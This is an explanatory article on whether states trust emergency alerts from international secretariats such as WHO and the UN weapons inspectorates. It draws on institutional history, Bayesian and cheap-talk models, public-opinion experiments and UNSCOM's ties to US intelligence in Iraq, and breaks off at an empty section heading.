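# Impartiality of international secretariats and whether rival states believe their emergency alerts

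## What international secretariats are and how they issue emergency alerts

An international secretariat consists of an international organisation's permanent staff and the official who heads it. Governments create the organisation, pay for it and vote on its decisions, and the secretariat does the daily work. In some fields, that work includes issuing alerts, which are public or confidential statements to governments that an emergency is happening or is likely. A secretariat can rarely force anyone to act on an alert.

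On 30 January 2020, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared the new coronavirus a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's highest level of alert. Countries outside China had 98 known cases. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2023), a review of how the world handled the pandemic, only a minority of countries then took comprehensive measures. New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam were among those that chose aggressive containment, and the Asian governments that the SARS epidemic of 2003 had hit hardest already had command structures for it. A large number of others waited until March. The Panel concluded that governments delayed because they did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting.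 Distrust of WHO is not part of that explanation, and an alert can fail even among governments that have no quarrel with the sender.

### Members, board and staff

An organisation's member states usually all meet in an assembly, such as the UN General Assembly. Between its meetings, a smaller group of states, the governing board, votes on decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a 35-member Board of Governors, and the UN has the 15-member Security Council. The diplomats in these bodies vote as their governments instruct them to, and nobody expects them to be impartial.

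An international secretariat is separate from the bodies in which governments sit, though Jean-Marie Guéhenno (2023) complains in *The International Civil Servant* that public debate about "the UN" often confuses the two. Guéhenno, who headed UN peacekeeping from 2000 to 2008, counts almost 120,000 staff across headquarters and field offices. The difference matters a good deal for alerts, because an alert is supposed to report what is true rather than record what governments want, as a vote does. But under the United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, a secretariat's main function is to assist those governmental bodies and carry out their decisions. The people who write an alert are therefore employed collectively by governments, including those it may embarrass.

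### From borrowed clerks to Article 100

Nineteenth-century governments set up international secretariats for practical reasons rather than to have someone neutral. As Tavadian recounts in *The international civil service* (2024), the host of a diplomatic conference usually lent its own officials as clerks, so their experience was not passed on when the next conference met in another capital. Permanent offices, such as those of the telegraph and postal unions, gave states one place to keep records and settle on common rules. Some worked under a single government, as the bureaux for industrial property and copyright did under Swiss supervision.

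The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, nearly got a staff of the old kind. Maurice Hankey, a British official whom the Allies had offered the post of Secretary-General, proposed nine national secretaries, each with a national staff. Eric Drummond, the British civil servant who took the job, wanted officials who answered to the Secretary-General alone. The argument for this was that governments needed someone to set out a problem objectively before they discussed it, and someone every member could trust to carry out the decision without national bias. In 1920 the League's Council adopted a report by the British statesman Arthur Balfour that took Drummond's side and held that staff, once appointed, served only the League. The Noblemaire Report of 1921 added competitive recruitment and warned that officials drawn from national ministries would keep thinking about promotion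 at home.

Under the same report, the Secretariat had to prepare papers for governments "without hazarding suggestions". Drummond followed this rule and did not condemn Japan in the Manchurian crisis of 1931. Some critics called this weak, but Tavadian defends him, arguing that members would have treated a condemnation as a gross excess of power. The League's staff were therefore fairly independent but had no authority to issue a warning about a member state.

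The independence did not last, either. The League's founding treaty did not mention it and required the Council to approve staff appointments. From the late 1920s, governments pushed to have their own people appointed, and diplomats on loan from Italy, Germany, Japan and Spain gradually filled posts that some of the ablest early officials had left. Drummond's successor, Joseph Avenol, expelled the British staff in June 1940 and, after the Germans took Paris, suggested to senior colleagues that they work with Hitler.

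Article 100 of the UN Charter (1945) forbids the Secretary-General and staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Under the same article, governments promise not to try to influence them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, with due regard to recruiting on a wide geographical basis. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, stressed in a 1961 Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, that the geographical clause was never meant to reserve posts for each ideology.

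After the Charter conference, some delegations proposed that each government approve the hiring of its own nationals, arguing that governments would then have confidence in the staff. The majority refused because approval would give governments a means of pressure. A government may well believe a secretariat more readily when people it has vetted work there, but every other government may believe it less for the same reason.

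Accounts differ on who proposed Article 100. Hammarskjöld credited the four powers that sponsored the conference, including the Soviet Union, while Tavadian names Canada, New Zealand and Uruguay. If Hammarskjöld was right, the Soviet Union had helped to write the rule that its leader seemed to think unworkable in 1961.

The Charter also gave the Secretary-General a power of alert that Drummond never had. Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council any matter that, in his or her opinion, may threaten international peace. Hammarskjöld noted that legal scholars read into this article a broad discretion to make inquiries first.

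### Hammarskjöld and the "neutral man"

When Hammarskjöld gave the lecture on 30 May 1961, UN troops were in the Congo and the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias. It proposed replacing the Secretary-General with a "troika" of three officials, who would speak for the Western, communist and non-aligned states. The journalist Walter Lippmann had just reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told him that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld told his Oxford audience that if Khrushchev was right, the world was back in 1919.

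Hammarskjöld's reply distinguished two demands that critics might mean by "neutrality". The first is that officials never take a stand on a political question, even when the Security Council has given them a task that requires one. The Charter rules this out. The second is that officials let no national interest or ideology influence them, which Hammarskjöld accepted as a basic duty. Like a judge, an official may have sympathies and ideals but must check that they do not influence decisions. At a press conference two weeks later, Hammarskjöld conceded that there is perhaps no neutral man, but maintained that there is neutral action.

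The Congo was a hard test of this. The Security Council had authorised military help to the country's central government, which then split into rival centres, each with foreign backers. Almost any decision, including stopping, would offend somebody. Hammarskjöld's method was to rely on the Charter, international law and earlier resolutions, consult governments privately, and use advisory committees that included opposed governments. He would report back as fully as circumstances allowed. Some decisions would still require personal judgement, and the only safeguard he names for that in the lecture is the official's integrity.

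This is a persuasive account of what a conscientious official can do, but it answers Khrushchev less well, because a hostile government cannot observe an official's conscience. The comparison with judges helps less than it seems to, since courts also give the losing side published reasons and often an appeal. Guéhenno faced this difficulty when dealing with Côte d'Ivoire, where France had major interests. Ivorians would see him as a Frenchman first, however loyal he was to the UN, so he shared such files openly with colleagues of other nationalities. Under the current *Standards of conduct*, staff should likewise consider how others may perceive what they do.

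The troika proposal was meant to address suspicion by giving each bloc its own official in the secretariat. Guéhenno interprets Hammarskjöld's refusal as fear of a secretariat in which opposing pressures would simply cancel out. If all three officials had to consent to each alert, no warning about a friend of any bloc would be issued.

### Independence, impartiality and neutrality

Tavadian observes that people often confuse these words, and sorts them by treating independence as a matter of relationships, impartiality as a state of mind and neutrality as the conduct that expresses it. A foreign ministry that has just received an alert has no access to anyone's state of mind. Definitions that refer to treatment and behaviour serve it better:

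- Independence is freedom from instructions, rewards and threats by any government or funder.
- Impartiality is applying the same standard of evidence and the same threshold to every state.
- Neutrality is taking no side in a dispute between states.

A secretariat can be independent of governments and still be partial. Suppose an inspectorate has lifetime contracts and a guaranteed budget, so that no government can pressure it, but most of its analysts trained in the same few countries. They accept one satellite image as proof against state A, but also require soil samples before they will name state B. An official on loan from a ministry is less independent but may still weigh all the evidence evenly, though a rival government has little reason to assume so.

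Suppose twenty states accept the same inspections and only one hides material. Inspectors who apply the same threshold to all twenty will report that state year after year and never report the others. The state will call this a campaign against it, and the number of reports will seem to support that claim. But the number can't settle whether the inspectors are biased, whereas comparing how they acted on similar evidence about other states would. A secretariat that spread its findings around to look fair would no longer be impartial.

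Neutrality comes under strain once an alert includes an attribution, which is a finding of who is responsible. A secretariat can warn that nerve gas has killed people in a town without taking a side, but finding that one army released the gas does take a side, however careful the chemistry. Hammarskjöld, who used "neutrality" to mean something close to impartiality, thought that if an official's respect for law and truth led to conflict with some interest, the conflict was a sign of neutrality.

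### The steps of an alert

A secretariat receives evidence and assesses it, and someone decides whether to issue an alert. States then receive the alert and may or may not act on it. The binding International Health Regulations of 2005 set out these steps for disease, and they were used during an Ebola outbreak in 2026.

WHO gets much of its evidence about health emergencies from the state with the most to lose by sending it. A government that detects an urgent health event must assess it within 48 hours, and must tell WHO within another 24 if the event meets two of four conditions: serious impact, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. That government can report late or leave things out. In security matters, a rival's intelligence service can choose to pass on only what damages its enemy. Even a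 scrupulous secretariat will issue one-sided alerts if it relies on such material.

Secretariat staff must decide how much evidence they need before issuing an alert. In January 2020, WHO based its advice to governments on the balance of existing evidence. The Independent Panel thought that, because the pathogen was new and respiratory, WHO could have told governments to assume human-to-human spread unless the evidence pointed the other way. Either approach can be impartial, but staff are biased if they wait for evidence when a powerful member is involved and assume spread when a weak one is, perhaps without noticing.

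At WHO, the Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected state. The two have 48 hours to agree, and a separate procedure applies if they cannot, according to *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal analysis on Völkerrechtsblog. The Director-General also hears an Emergency Committee of outside experts. That committee was split over the coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, although the Panel believes the outbreak already met the criteria. The Director-General declared an emergency a week later.

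On 17 May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda after speaking to both health ministers. He convened the committee only afterwards, and it agreed two days after the declaration. He described this as the first declaration of its kind made before a committee met (WHO, 2026). A single decision-maker acts faster than a committee but attracts all the suspicion and lobbying. Where a governing board has to vote, allies of the state in question may be able to block the alert.

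The wording of an alert can bias it, and so can telling some governments before others. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) declared an international emergency but stated that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a "pandemic emergency", the highest category. Governments can also misunderstand a clear alert. In February 2020, many apparently did not realise that WHO had already issued its highest level of alert, and there were loud calls for it to use the word "pandemic", which the International Health Regulations did not then define.

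WHO's recommendations are not binding. States may go further if they can justify it on public health grounds and notify WHO within 48 hours. The chair of the Ebola committee, Lucille Blumberg, said that travel restrictions were not recommended, according to Oelrich's report *WHO* for the news agency dpa. Within days of the declaration, the United States barred travellers from the two countries and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Both governments evidently believed that there was a dangerous outbreak but ignored WHO's advice, so compliance is a poor measure of whether states believe an alert.

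### The accused state and the warned state

An alert has two audiences. The accused state is the one whose territory, conduct or companies the alert concerns, and a warned state is one that receives the alert and must decide whether to act. A state can be "accused" in this sense without being at fault. The Congolese government had done nothing wrong in May 2026, and WHO thanked it for its cooperation, but its people still faced closed borders.

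The accused state worries about false or exaggerated alarms. It also worries that the secretariat would not have raised an alarm about another state on the same evidence, and that inspectors are gathering more information than they need. A warned state worries more that an alert will be withheld, delayed or softened because the accused state has influence. It also has reason to fear false alarms, since precautions cost money. How much it should do in response to an alert from a secretariat it only half trusts depends on how likely the alert is to be true. Perceived bias is the belief that a secretariat raises false alarms about some states or stays silent about others.

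Measures that reassure the accused state can alarm the rival state being warned, and vice versa. The accused state sees the duty to consult it before declaring an emergency as a fair hearing, but a rival may see it as two days of private lobbying. Publishing the underlying evidence tends to have the opposite effect, since it lets the warned state check the claim but may expose things that the accused state had legitimate reasons to keep secret.

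A government can be a warned state in one emergency and an accused state in another, or both in the same one. In May 2026 Uganda was both. It was warned because travellers were bringing Ebola across the Congolese border, and accused because the declaration named it. Uganda reported its two confirmed cases to WHO and postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people. The American entry ban kept out Ugandan citizens, among others.

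## How a suspicious state weighs an alert

A state that receives an alert from a secretariat it only half trusts still has to decide how likely the alert is to be true. It can do this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, once it has estimated three numbers: the chance of an emergency before the alert, how often the secretariat issues an alert when an emergency is real, and how often it issues one when nothing is wrong (the false-alarm rate). Two states can agree on the first two numbers and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about the false-alarm rate.

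### From an alert to a belief

Suppose that 2% of worrying events of some kind turn out to be emergencies, and that a secretariat issues an alert in 90% of those. A state that trusts the secretariat believes the secretariat also issues false alarms for 1% of the harmless events. Out of 10,000 events, 200 are emergencies, which lead to 180 alerts. The 9,800 harmless events lead to another 98. Since 180 of the 278 alerts are true, this state should put the chance of an emergency at about 65% when it receives an alert.

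Its rival suspects the secretariat of raising false alarms over 10% of harmless events. The rival therefore expects 980 false alarms alongside the same 180 true ones, so an alert raises its estimate of the chance of an emergency to only about 16%. That is still nearly eight times its estimate before the alert, so the rival isn't dismissing the alert.

If p is the chance of an emergency beforehand, h the share of real emergencies that lead to an alert and f the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

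belief after an alert = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

The same calculation is easier with odds. Before the alert, the odds of an emergency are 1 to 49. An alert multiplies them by h ÷ f, which is 90 for the trusting state and 9 for its rival.

The false-alarm rate matters this much because emergencies are rare. If 20% of such events were emergencies, even the suspicious rival would think an emergency 69% likely after an alert. Perceived bias therefore weakens warnings about rare events most, and states also have the least experience of their own with these events.

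### When a belief is strong enough to act on

A state does not need to be sure before it acts. Suppose precautions cost $5 billion and would avoid a $20 billion loss if the emergency is real. Acting pays, on average, when the chance of an emergency is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided, which here is 25%. The trusting state puts the chance at 65% and should act, while its rival puts it at 16% and should not. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about the secretariat.

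The rival would act if it thought the false-alarm rate was below about 5.5%, which is still far higher than the trusting state's estimate. Even with its current suspicions, it would act if the first precautions cost $2 billion instead of $5 billion, because the threshold for acting would then fall to 10%. A secretariat cannot repair its reputation in the middle of an emergency, but it may be able to ask for less expensive precautions first.

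This threshold assumes that precautions work fully and that the state cares only about average losses. A state that halts a programme because of an alert may also lose ground to a competitor that carries on, and it will weigh that loss when deciding whether to act. So a rival state may have a higher threshold as well as being less likely to believe the alert.

### Suspicion with a direction

States that distrust a secretariat more often think it favours a particular power, its patron, than that it raises false alarms about every state. They find an alert about the patron unusually convincing, because the secretariat is unlikely to raise one on weak evidence. If a suspicious state puts the false-alarm rate for such alerts at 0.2% and assumes the secretariat still reports 90% of the patron's emergencies, an alert raises its belief that the emergency is real to about 90%. If it assumes the secretariat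 reports only 40% and hides the rest, an alert still raises its belief to about 80%.

The damage appears when the secretariat is silent. Silence from a secretariat that reports 90% of emergencies and has a 1% false-alarm rate lowers the chance of an emergency from 2% to about 0.2%. Silence from one that hides 60% of emergencies lowers it only to about 1.2%. Both figures are far below the 25% threshold, but the difference can still matter for precautions that are a small burden compared with the disaster they prevent. A state that would relax these at 0.2% may keep them going at 1.2%. It will also keep paying for its own spies and laboratories, one of the expenses a common secretariat was supposed to save.

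Independent evidence can make up for distrust. Suppose the suspicious state obtains a laboratory result that is ten times likelier in a real emergency than in a harmless event. Its belief that the emergency is real rises from 16% after the alert to 65%, the level it would have reached from the alert alone had it trusted the secretariat. But the state must believe the evidence is independent. If it thinks the same foreign intelligence service supplied both the laboratory sample and the secretariat's case, the laboratory result adds little to the alert. Sharing raw data, as nuclear-test monitors do with member states, lets a government's own experts weigh the evidence.

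### Cheap talk

A false-alarm rate of 10% could come from poor instruments or inexperienced staff, but rivals worry more about motive. Game theory describes this problem using the idea of "cheap talk", a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that commits nobody to anything and that the receiver can't check. Such a message can still carry information if the sender and receiver want roughly the same thing.

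A state may ignore alerts when it and the secretariat disagree about how likely an emergency must be to justify action. Suppose a secretariat pays nothing for precautions and wants states to act whenever the chance of an emergency is above 5%. The state, which does pay, wants to act only above 25%. In half of the cases the secretariat reviews, its evidence points to a chance of 8%, and in the other half to 40%. It wants action in both, so it issues the same grave alert each time. The state works this out and concludes that an alert means a 24% chance on average, just below its threshold. It therefore ignores every alert, including those where the secretariat's estimate is 40% and both would have wanted to act. The secretariat has not crudely lied about the facts and may sincerely think it is being careful.

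Fang and Stone's *International Organizations as Policy Advisors* traces this general result to a 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel, in which messages carry less information as the two sides' interests diverge. Later work by Calvert and by Kydd added that a biased adviser or mediator can be believed when its message runs against its known bias, as in the example of an alert about a patron.

That exception is little help to an organisation whose job is to give warnings. Fang and Stone point out that if governments think WHO is inclined towards extreme precautions, its warnings will always match its supposed bias, even when the danger is real. But an alert is rarely pure cheap talk, because a secretariat that expects to issue alerts for decades loses credibility each time one turns out to be false, provided that states can eventually find out.

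### When governments follow an organisation's advice

Fang and Stone try to solve this problem by adding a third player. Their model has an international organisation, a government and a domestic expert, such as a health official. There is an even chance of a crisis. The organisation gets imperfect evidence and sends a public message. The government then either sets the policy itself or leaves the decision to the expert, whose evidence is better than the organisation's. All three want the policy to fit the facts, but only the government bears the burden of changing it.

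If everyone knows the expert is unbiased, the government ignores the organisation. In an invented example, the organisation's evidence is right 70% of the time and the expert's 90%, and the cost of change is in the middle range, where a believed warning would persuade the government to call in the expert. If the organisation's evidence points to no crisis and it reports this honestly, the government does nothing, which is the wrong policy 30% of the time. If it sounds the alarm anyway, the expert takes over and is wrong only 10% of the time. The organisation therefore prefers to raise a false alarm, and because the government knows this, it learns nothing from any alarm.

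The result changes if the expert may be a zealot who would order full precautions whatever the evidence. If the chance of this is 40%, policy after a false alarm would be wrong 34% of the time, mostly through needless precautions, compared with 30% after an honest report. The organisation therefore has a reason to warn only when it sees a crisis, which makes its warnings informative. Fang and Stone conclude that organisations are most credible when they are more moderate than the activists in a country's own debate. If the suspected bias is towards doing nothing, the effect disappears, because a false alarm then carries no risk for the organisation.

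Fang and Stone apply this argument to China. Health professionals there wanted precautions against SARS regardless, but party officials would accept publicity only if the outbreak proved severe. They also note that in 2007, when a major international climate report came out, China's Politburo held its first study session on climate change and an engineer from outside the Communist Party became science minister. These cases illustrate the argument but are a weak test of it, because China had other reasons to take both problems seriously.

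Governments do often hand technical decisions to specialists when a warning comes in, as in the model, but the model otherwise fits emergencies poorly. Crises in the model happen half the time, whereas real ones are rare, so false alarms can much more easily outnumber true ones. The model also has only one government, and its organisation ignores the cost of precautions but otherwise sincerely wants the right policy. It therefore does not cover a secretariat that a state suspects of working for its enemy.

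### When two governments might prefer a biased official

*A Servant of Two Masters* (Johns 2007) includes a second government. In its model, an international official knows how a given policy would turn out, but the two policymakers do not. The official sends messages that both can see, and the two then bargain over what to do. If both must keep to the bargain, they do best with a "moderate" official. If at least one of them can leave the negotiations and act alone, a "biased" official can be the better choice. Johns illustrates the model with the UN weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 2003.

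The second result is the relevant one because almost any state can act alone in an emergency, by closing a border or bombing a suspected site. It counts against the common assumption that an alert body should be led by someone halfway between the rivals. The earlier example of an alert about a patron suggests how a biased official might help. A government about to use force may disregard a call for patience from someone it considers soft, but listen to the same call from an official who shares its fears.

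Johns shows that a biased official can be best, but not that one usually is. In the model, the official sends one message to two policymakers who agree on a joint policy, while an alert may go to nearly two hundred states that each decide for themselves. Rivals also tend to disagree about which way an official leans. An inspector who seems reassuringly tough to one state may look like an enemy agent to another, and so gain credibility with the first but lose it with the second.

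### Does it help that the warning comes from WHO?

Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning in surveys, but the experiments and opinion studies that follow all measure the views of the public, not of governments.

Kim, Woo and Yang (2026), in *Effect of international organizations' direct engagement with the public*, surveyed 2,865 American adults in April 2022. Everyone read the same four WHO statements correcting myths about COVID-19. The researchers told one group that the guidance came from "public health officials" and three groups that it came from WHO. Of those three, one read a plain description of the organisation, another also read that it had more than 8,000 leading experts, and the third read that observers had raised concerns about its deference to China and its slowness in declaring an emergency.

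Naming WHO as the source did not significantly change how much people trusted the guidance, whichever description they read. Political independents trusted the guidance more when they had read about WHO's experts. Republicans rated it about 0.2 points lower on a four-point scale when it came from WHO, and the description of the experts barely reduced that gap. Kim and colleagues call the party results suggestive, and they had not registered their prediction about independents in advance.

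Kim and colleagues suggest that the China paragraph had a weak effect because Republicans may already have thought WHO politicised, and independents may have seen no connection between China and the quality of advice on masks and hand sanitiser. The second explanation makes sense in Bayesian terms, since a suspicion that WHO protects China should change how people read an alert about China, or WHO's silence about it, but has little bearing on whether a shared bottle of sanitiser is safe. The experiment did not include a message to which the supposed bias would be relevant.

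An experiment in Taiwan came closer to that. In May and June 2021, as a COVID-19 outbreak spread across the island, 950 adults said whether their government should buy vaccines. Each respondent read about either "foreign" or Chinese vaccines, with or without WHO approval. Support for buying Chinese vaccines was 38% without any mention of WHO and 48% with its approval. Support for buying foreign vaccines in general was lower with WHO approval, at 85% compared with 96%.

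The proposed explanation is relative trust. Approval helped a Chinese vaccine among people who trusted WHO more than they trusted China, and hurt foreign vaccines among people who trusted WHO no more than the United States. On this account, an endorsement from a less trusted body makes people wonder why the product needed it. The second result may have a simpler explanation, however. WHO had approved a Chinese vaccine in May, so "approved by the WHO" could have made some respondents think of Chinese products instead of American or German ones. The rise for Chinese vaccines is easier to interpret, and suggests that a state with poor credibility can gain some from an international body's endorsement, even among people with reasons to dislike both.

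### When an accusation backfires

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, tested a model close to the Bayesian example above. In October 2024 they surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, which they chose because none consistently sides with the West or its adversaries. Respondents first estimated how likely Russia was to have broken the laws of war, and rated their trust in the United States and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes. All then read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some also read that the ICC had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read that the United States had accused them.

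In this model, a person has one estimate of how often a source is right, which applies to both guilty and innocent parties. Someone who thinks a source is right 80% of the time expects it to accuse 80% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent. If the estimate is below 50%, the person thinks the source is more likely to accuse the innocent than the guilty, so an accusation should lower their belief that the accused is guilty. Chaudoin and Lim call this backlash. The suspicious state in the earlier example is far from this backlash, because it thinks an alert is nine times more likely when there is a real emergency than when there is none.

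Across the whole sample, the American accusation slightly reduced belief in Russian guilt and the ICC's had almost no effect. But responses to the ICC differed by group. Among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, belief rose from 62 to 65 on a 100-point scale. Among those who distrusted it and had thought Russia guilty, belief fell from 77 to 74. Neither shift is quite significant at the 5% level on its own, but the difference between them is. The American accusation lowered belief by more than 4 points among people who distrusted the United States and already thought Russia guilty.

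The shifts are small, which is not surprising after two and a half years of war and news coverage. They also concern an accusation about past crimes, on which people may have taken sides, rather than an emergency that threatens them. They do support the idea that the same statement can push two audiences apart. A secretariat that looks only at average reactions could wrongly conclude that its statement had no effect.

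Making the accusation also changed trust in the accuser, lowering it by about 1.5 points for the United States and raising it by about 1.8 for the ICC. The model did not predict this split, and if anything implied a weaker gain for the ICC, which people trusted more to begin with. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that respondents assumed a court had weighed evidence under a set procedure before speaking, but did not assume this of a government. If they are right, a secretariat could earn some trust through its procedure even from people who doubt its conclusion. But the survey did not ask about procedure, so this remains a guess.

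A direct test would change what people know about an organisation and keep its message the same. *In International Organizations We Trust?* (Chang, Oh and Thompson, 2025) describes a plan for such a test in the United States. The plan varies whether respondents read about WHO's legal authority, wide membership or independent expert staff before they consider its advice on borders.

### Advice that people never hear

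Trust in a message matters only if the message arrives. Kobayashi, Cilizoglu and colleagues (2023), in *No Entry in a Pandemic*, asked people in Britain and the United States in December 2020 to imagine a disease spreading in a neighbouring country. Hearing that WHO recommended against closing borders lowered the probability of supporting closure by 0.13 in Britain and 0.11 in the United States. When respondents also heard that their country had agreed to follow such guidance, the reductions were 0.23 and 0.20. These are large effects for a sentence or two of text, especially when most people's instinct is to close the border.

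Yet almost every government restricted travel in 2020, generally with public support. Kobayashi and colleagues searched the first six months of pandemic reporting by 66 outlets in six English-speaking countries and found almost no coverage of WHO's advice on borders. Their explanation is that the public did not know about the advice.

Opposition parties could in theory have told them. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, tested this with 3,122 people in Britain and 2,987 in the United States, using an invented news story in which the government was leaning towards a travel ban because of a new strain of flu. Support for the ban was lower when the opposition criticised it than when the opposition backed it. Support fell by roughly another 0.3 standard deviations when the critics cited WHO guidance, but a large majority still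 wanted the ban.

Citing WHO did not significantly improve people's confidence in the opposition relative to the government, and in Britain criticising the ban without WHO's support lowered it. Confidence in WHO did not change either. Parties therefore have little reason to pass on an international body's unwelcome advice, even when it would persuade voters. The same may be true of warnings, although a frightening warning is more newsworthy than advice to stay calm and depends less on parties to spread it.

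### Confidence during an emergency

These experiments record what people think a few minutes after reading something. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization*, studied a longer period, using World Values Survey answers from 44,775 people in 40 countries between 2017 and 2020. They compared people interviewed before and after the pandemic began, and checked whether the difference varied with how many cases a country had. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to separate the effect of the pandemic from other changes over time.

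They estimate that each standard deviation of extra pandemic severity multiplied the odds of having confidence in WHO by 0.54. If 60% of a population had confidence, that would lower the share to about 45%. But in the raw figures, 75.5% of people interviewed after the outbreak had confidence in WHO, compared with 59.1% of those interviewed before it. Both results can be right if the later interviews were in countries that trusted WHO more. That is quite possible, because the World Values Survey is normally conducted once per round in each country, so the people interviewed in 2020 mostly lived in different countries from those interviewed earlier. This also makes the estimate fragile, because the method has to treat differences between countries as changes within them.

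If the estimate is roughly right, people thought less of WHO where the disease was worse, even though WHO's conduct in 2020 was the same for everybody. How badly a place suffered has no obvious connection with whether WHO's alerts were accurate, so a secretariat could issue a correct warning and still lose the confidence of those who suffered most.

### From publics to governments

Voters' opinions matter to governments, particularly when precautions are expensive or unpopular. But a government judges an alert differently from someone answering a survey. It may have its own laboratories, satellites and spies, so the alert is only one piece of evidence among several, and its officials may have dealt with the secretariat's staff for years. Unlike a survey respondent, it also has reasons to hide what it believes. An accused state or its ally can denounce an alert in public while quietly taking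 precautions.

Governments' actions are therefore better evidence than their statements, though they are hard to interpret. According to Think Global Health's *Border Management After COVID-19*, about a quarter of states restricted trade or travel against WHO's advice during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014. During COVID-19 every country imposed some kind of border measure. Later experience suggested that such measures had some public health benefits, so governments that ignored WHO's advice may have done so for sound health reasons rather than out of distrust.

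*The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (2022) found that the number of states restricting their borders rose after WHO declared an emergency and again after it described the outbreak as a pandemic. It argues that WHO's information about a disease's spread and severity leads governments to impose the restrictions WHO advises against, because they face no penalty for ignoring the advice. The timing alone cannot prove this, since the virus was spreading in the same weeks and governments could see that for themselves. If the argument is correct, governments in 2020 believed the alert but ignored the advice, as the United States and Canada did over Ebola in 2026.

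## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The United Nations sent two successive organisations to look for banned weapons in Iraq. The first, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), collapsed amid partly true accusations that it was a cover for American spying. The Security Council replaced it in 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had stricter rules on staff and intelligence. In early 2003, UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported that they had found no evidence of revived weapons programmes, but the United States still invaded.

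### An inspectorate on loan

After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council's Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear part and UNSCOM handled the rest. Other states could not buy Iraq's oil until it complied. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's public inquiry into the later war, that the UN had expected such severe sanctions to produce a quick and full declaration. But Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. It also destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without inviting the inspectors, which broke the resolution and made it very hard to prove later that the weapons were gone.

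UNSCOM had a very small permanent headquarters and borrowed its inspectors from more than 40 countries, according to the *New York Times* article *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999). Some came from special forces, and UNSCOM could not check their backgrounds. Its American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, did not think this could be avoided: "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts." Teams of up to nearly 100 people flew in through Bahrain, where they attended briefings at an American marine base before each inspection and reported back afterwards. The IAEA's inspectors did not use the base, and Blix thought the arrangement was unwise.

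Other governments besides the United States also took advantage of lending staff to UNSCOM. UNSCOM officials believed that Russians had warned Iraq of inspections in advance. In 1998 Russia and France added "political advisers" to the permanent staff, and colleagues from other countries said the advisers were there to monitor and influence the work.

Accounts of UNSCOM's funding differ. Crossette wrote that it depended on "handouts, especially from Washington" until about 1997, when it began to receive money from the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that frozen Iraqi assets had paid for it at first. Even if he is right, UNSCOM relied on governments for people, aircraft and surveillance equipment.

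### How the United States listened in

Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in August 1995, and the information that emerged afterwards showed how much Iraq had been hiding. UNSCOM set up a unit, led by a Russian and a Briton, to investigate the concealment, and asked governments for better surveillance equipment. But the elite troops who moved the hidden weapons material also guarded Saddam, so anyone who listened to their radios to find missiles would also learn how Iraq protected him. Ekéus later said he had realised this could lead to charges of spying on Saddam.

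For nearly three years, the United States intermittently monitored these forces' coded radio traffic with equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). American officials confirmed that they had supplied equipment at UNSCOM's request. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, reports that they gave the intelligence relevant to disarmament to Duelfer and to Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, and kept other material for themselves. Ekéus had protested about this kind of arrangement long before it became public. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* recounts that in September 1996 he gave the CIA director a memo complaining that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" that year without being allowed to see the data.

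In March 1999 the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed American officials, reported a separate operation, which Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. According to the report, American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They hid antennas in the equipment that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House declined to comment directly on the report.

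UNSCOM was much more at fault for the radio monitoring than for the hidden antennas, though the difference would have mattered little to an Iraqi general whose conversations ended up in Washington. UNSCOM had asked for the radio equipment for its own work and then lost control of what the equipment collected. If the *Post* was right about the antennas, the United States deceived UNSCOM as well as Iraq.

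### The reaction in 1999

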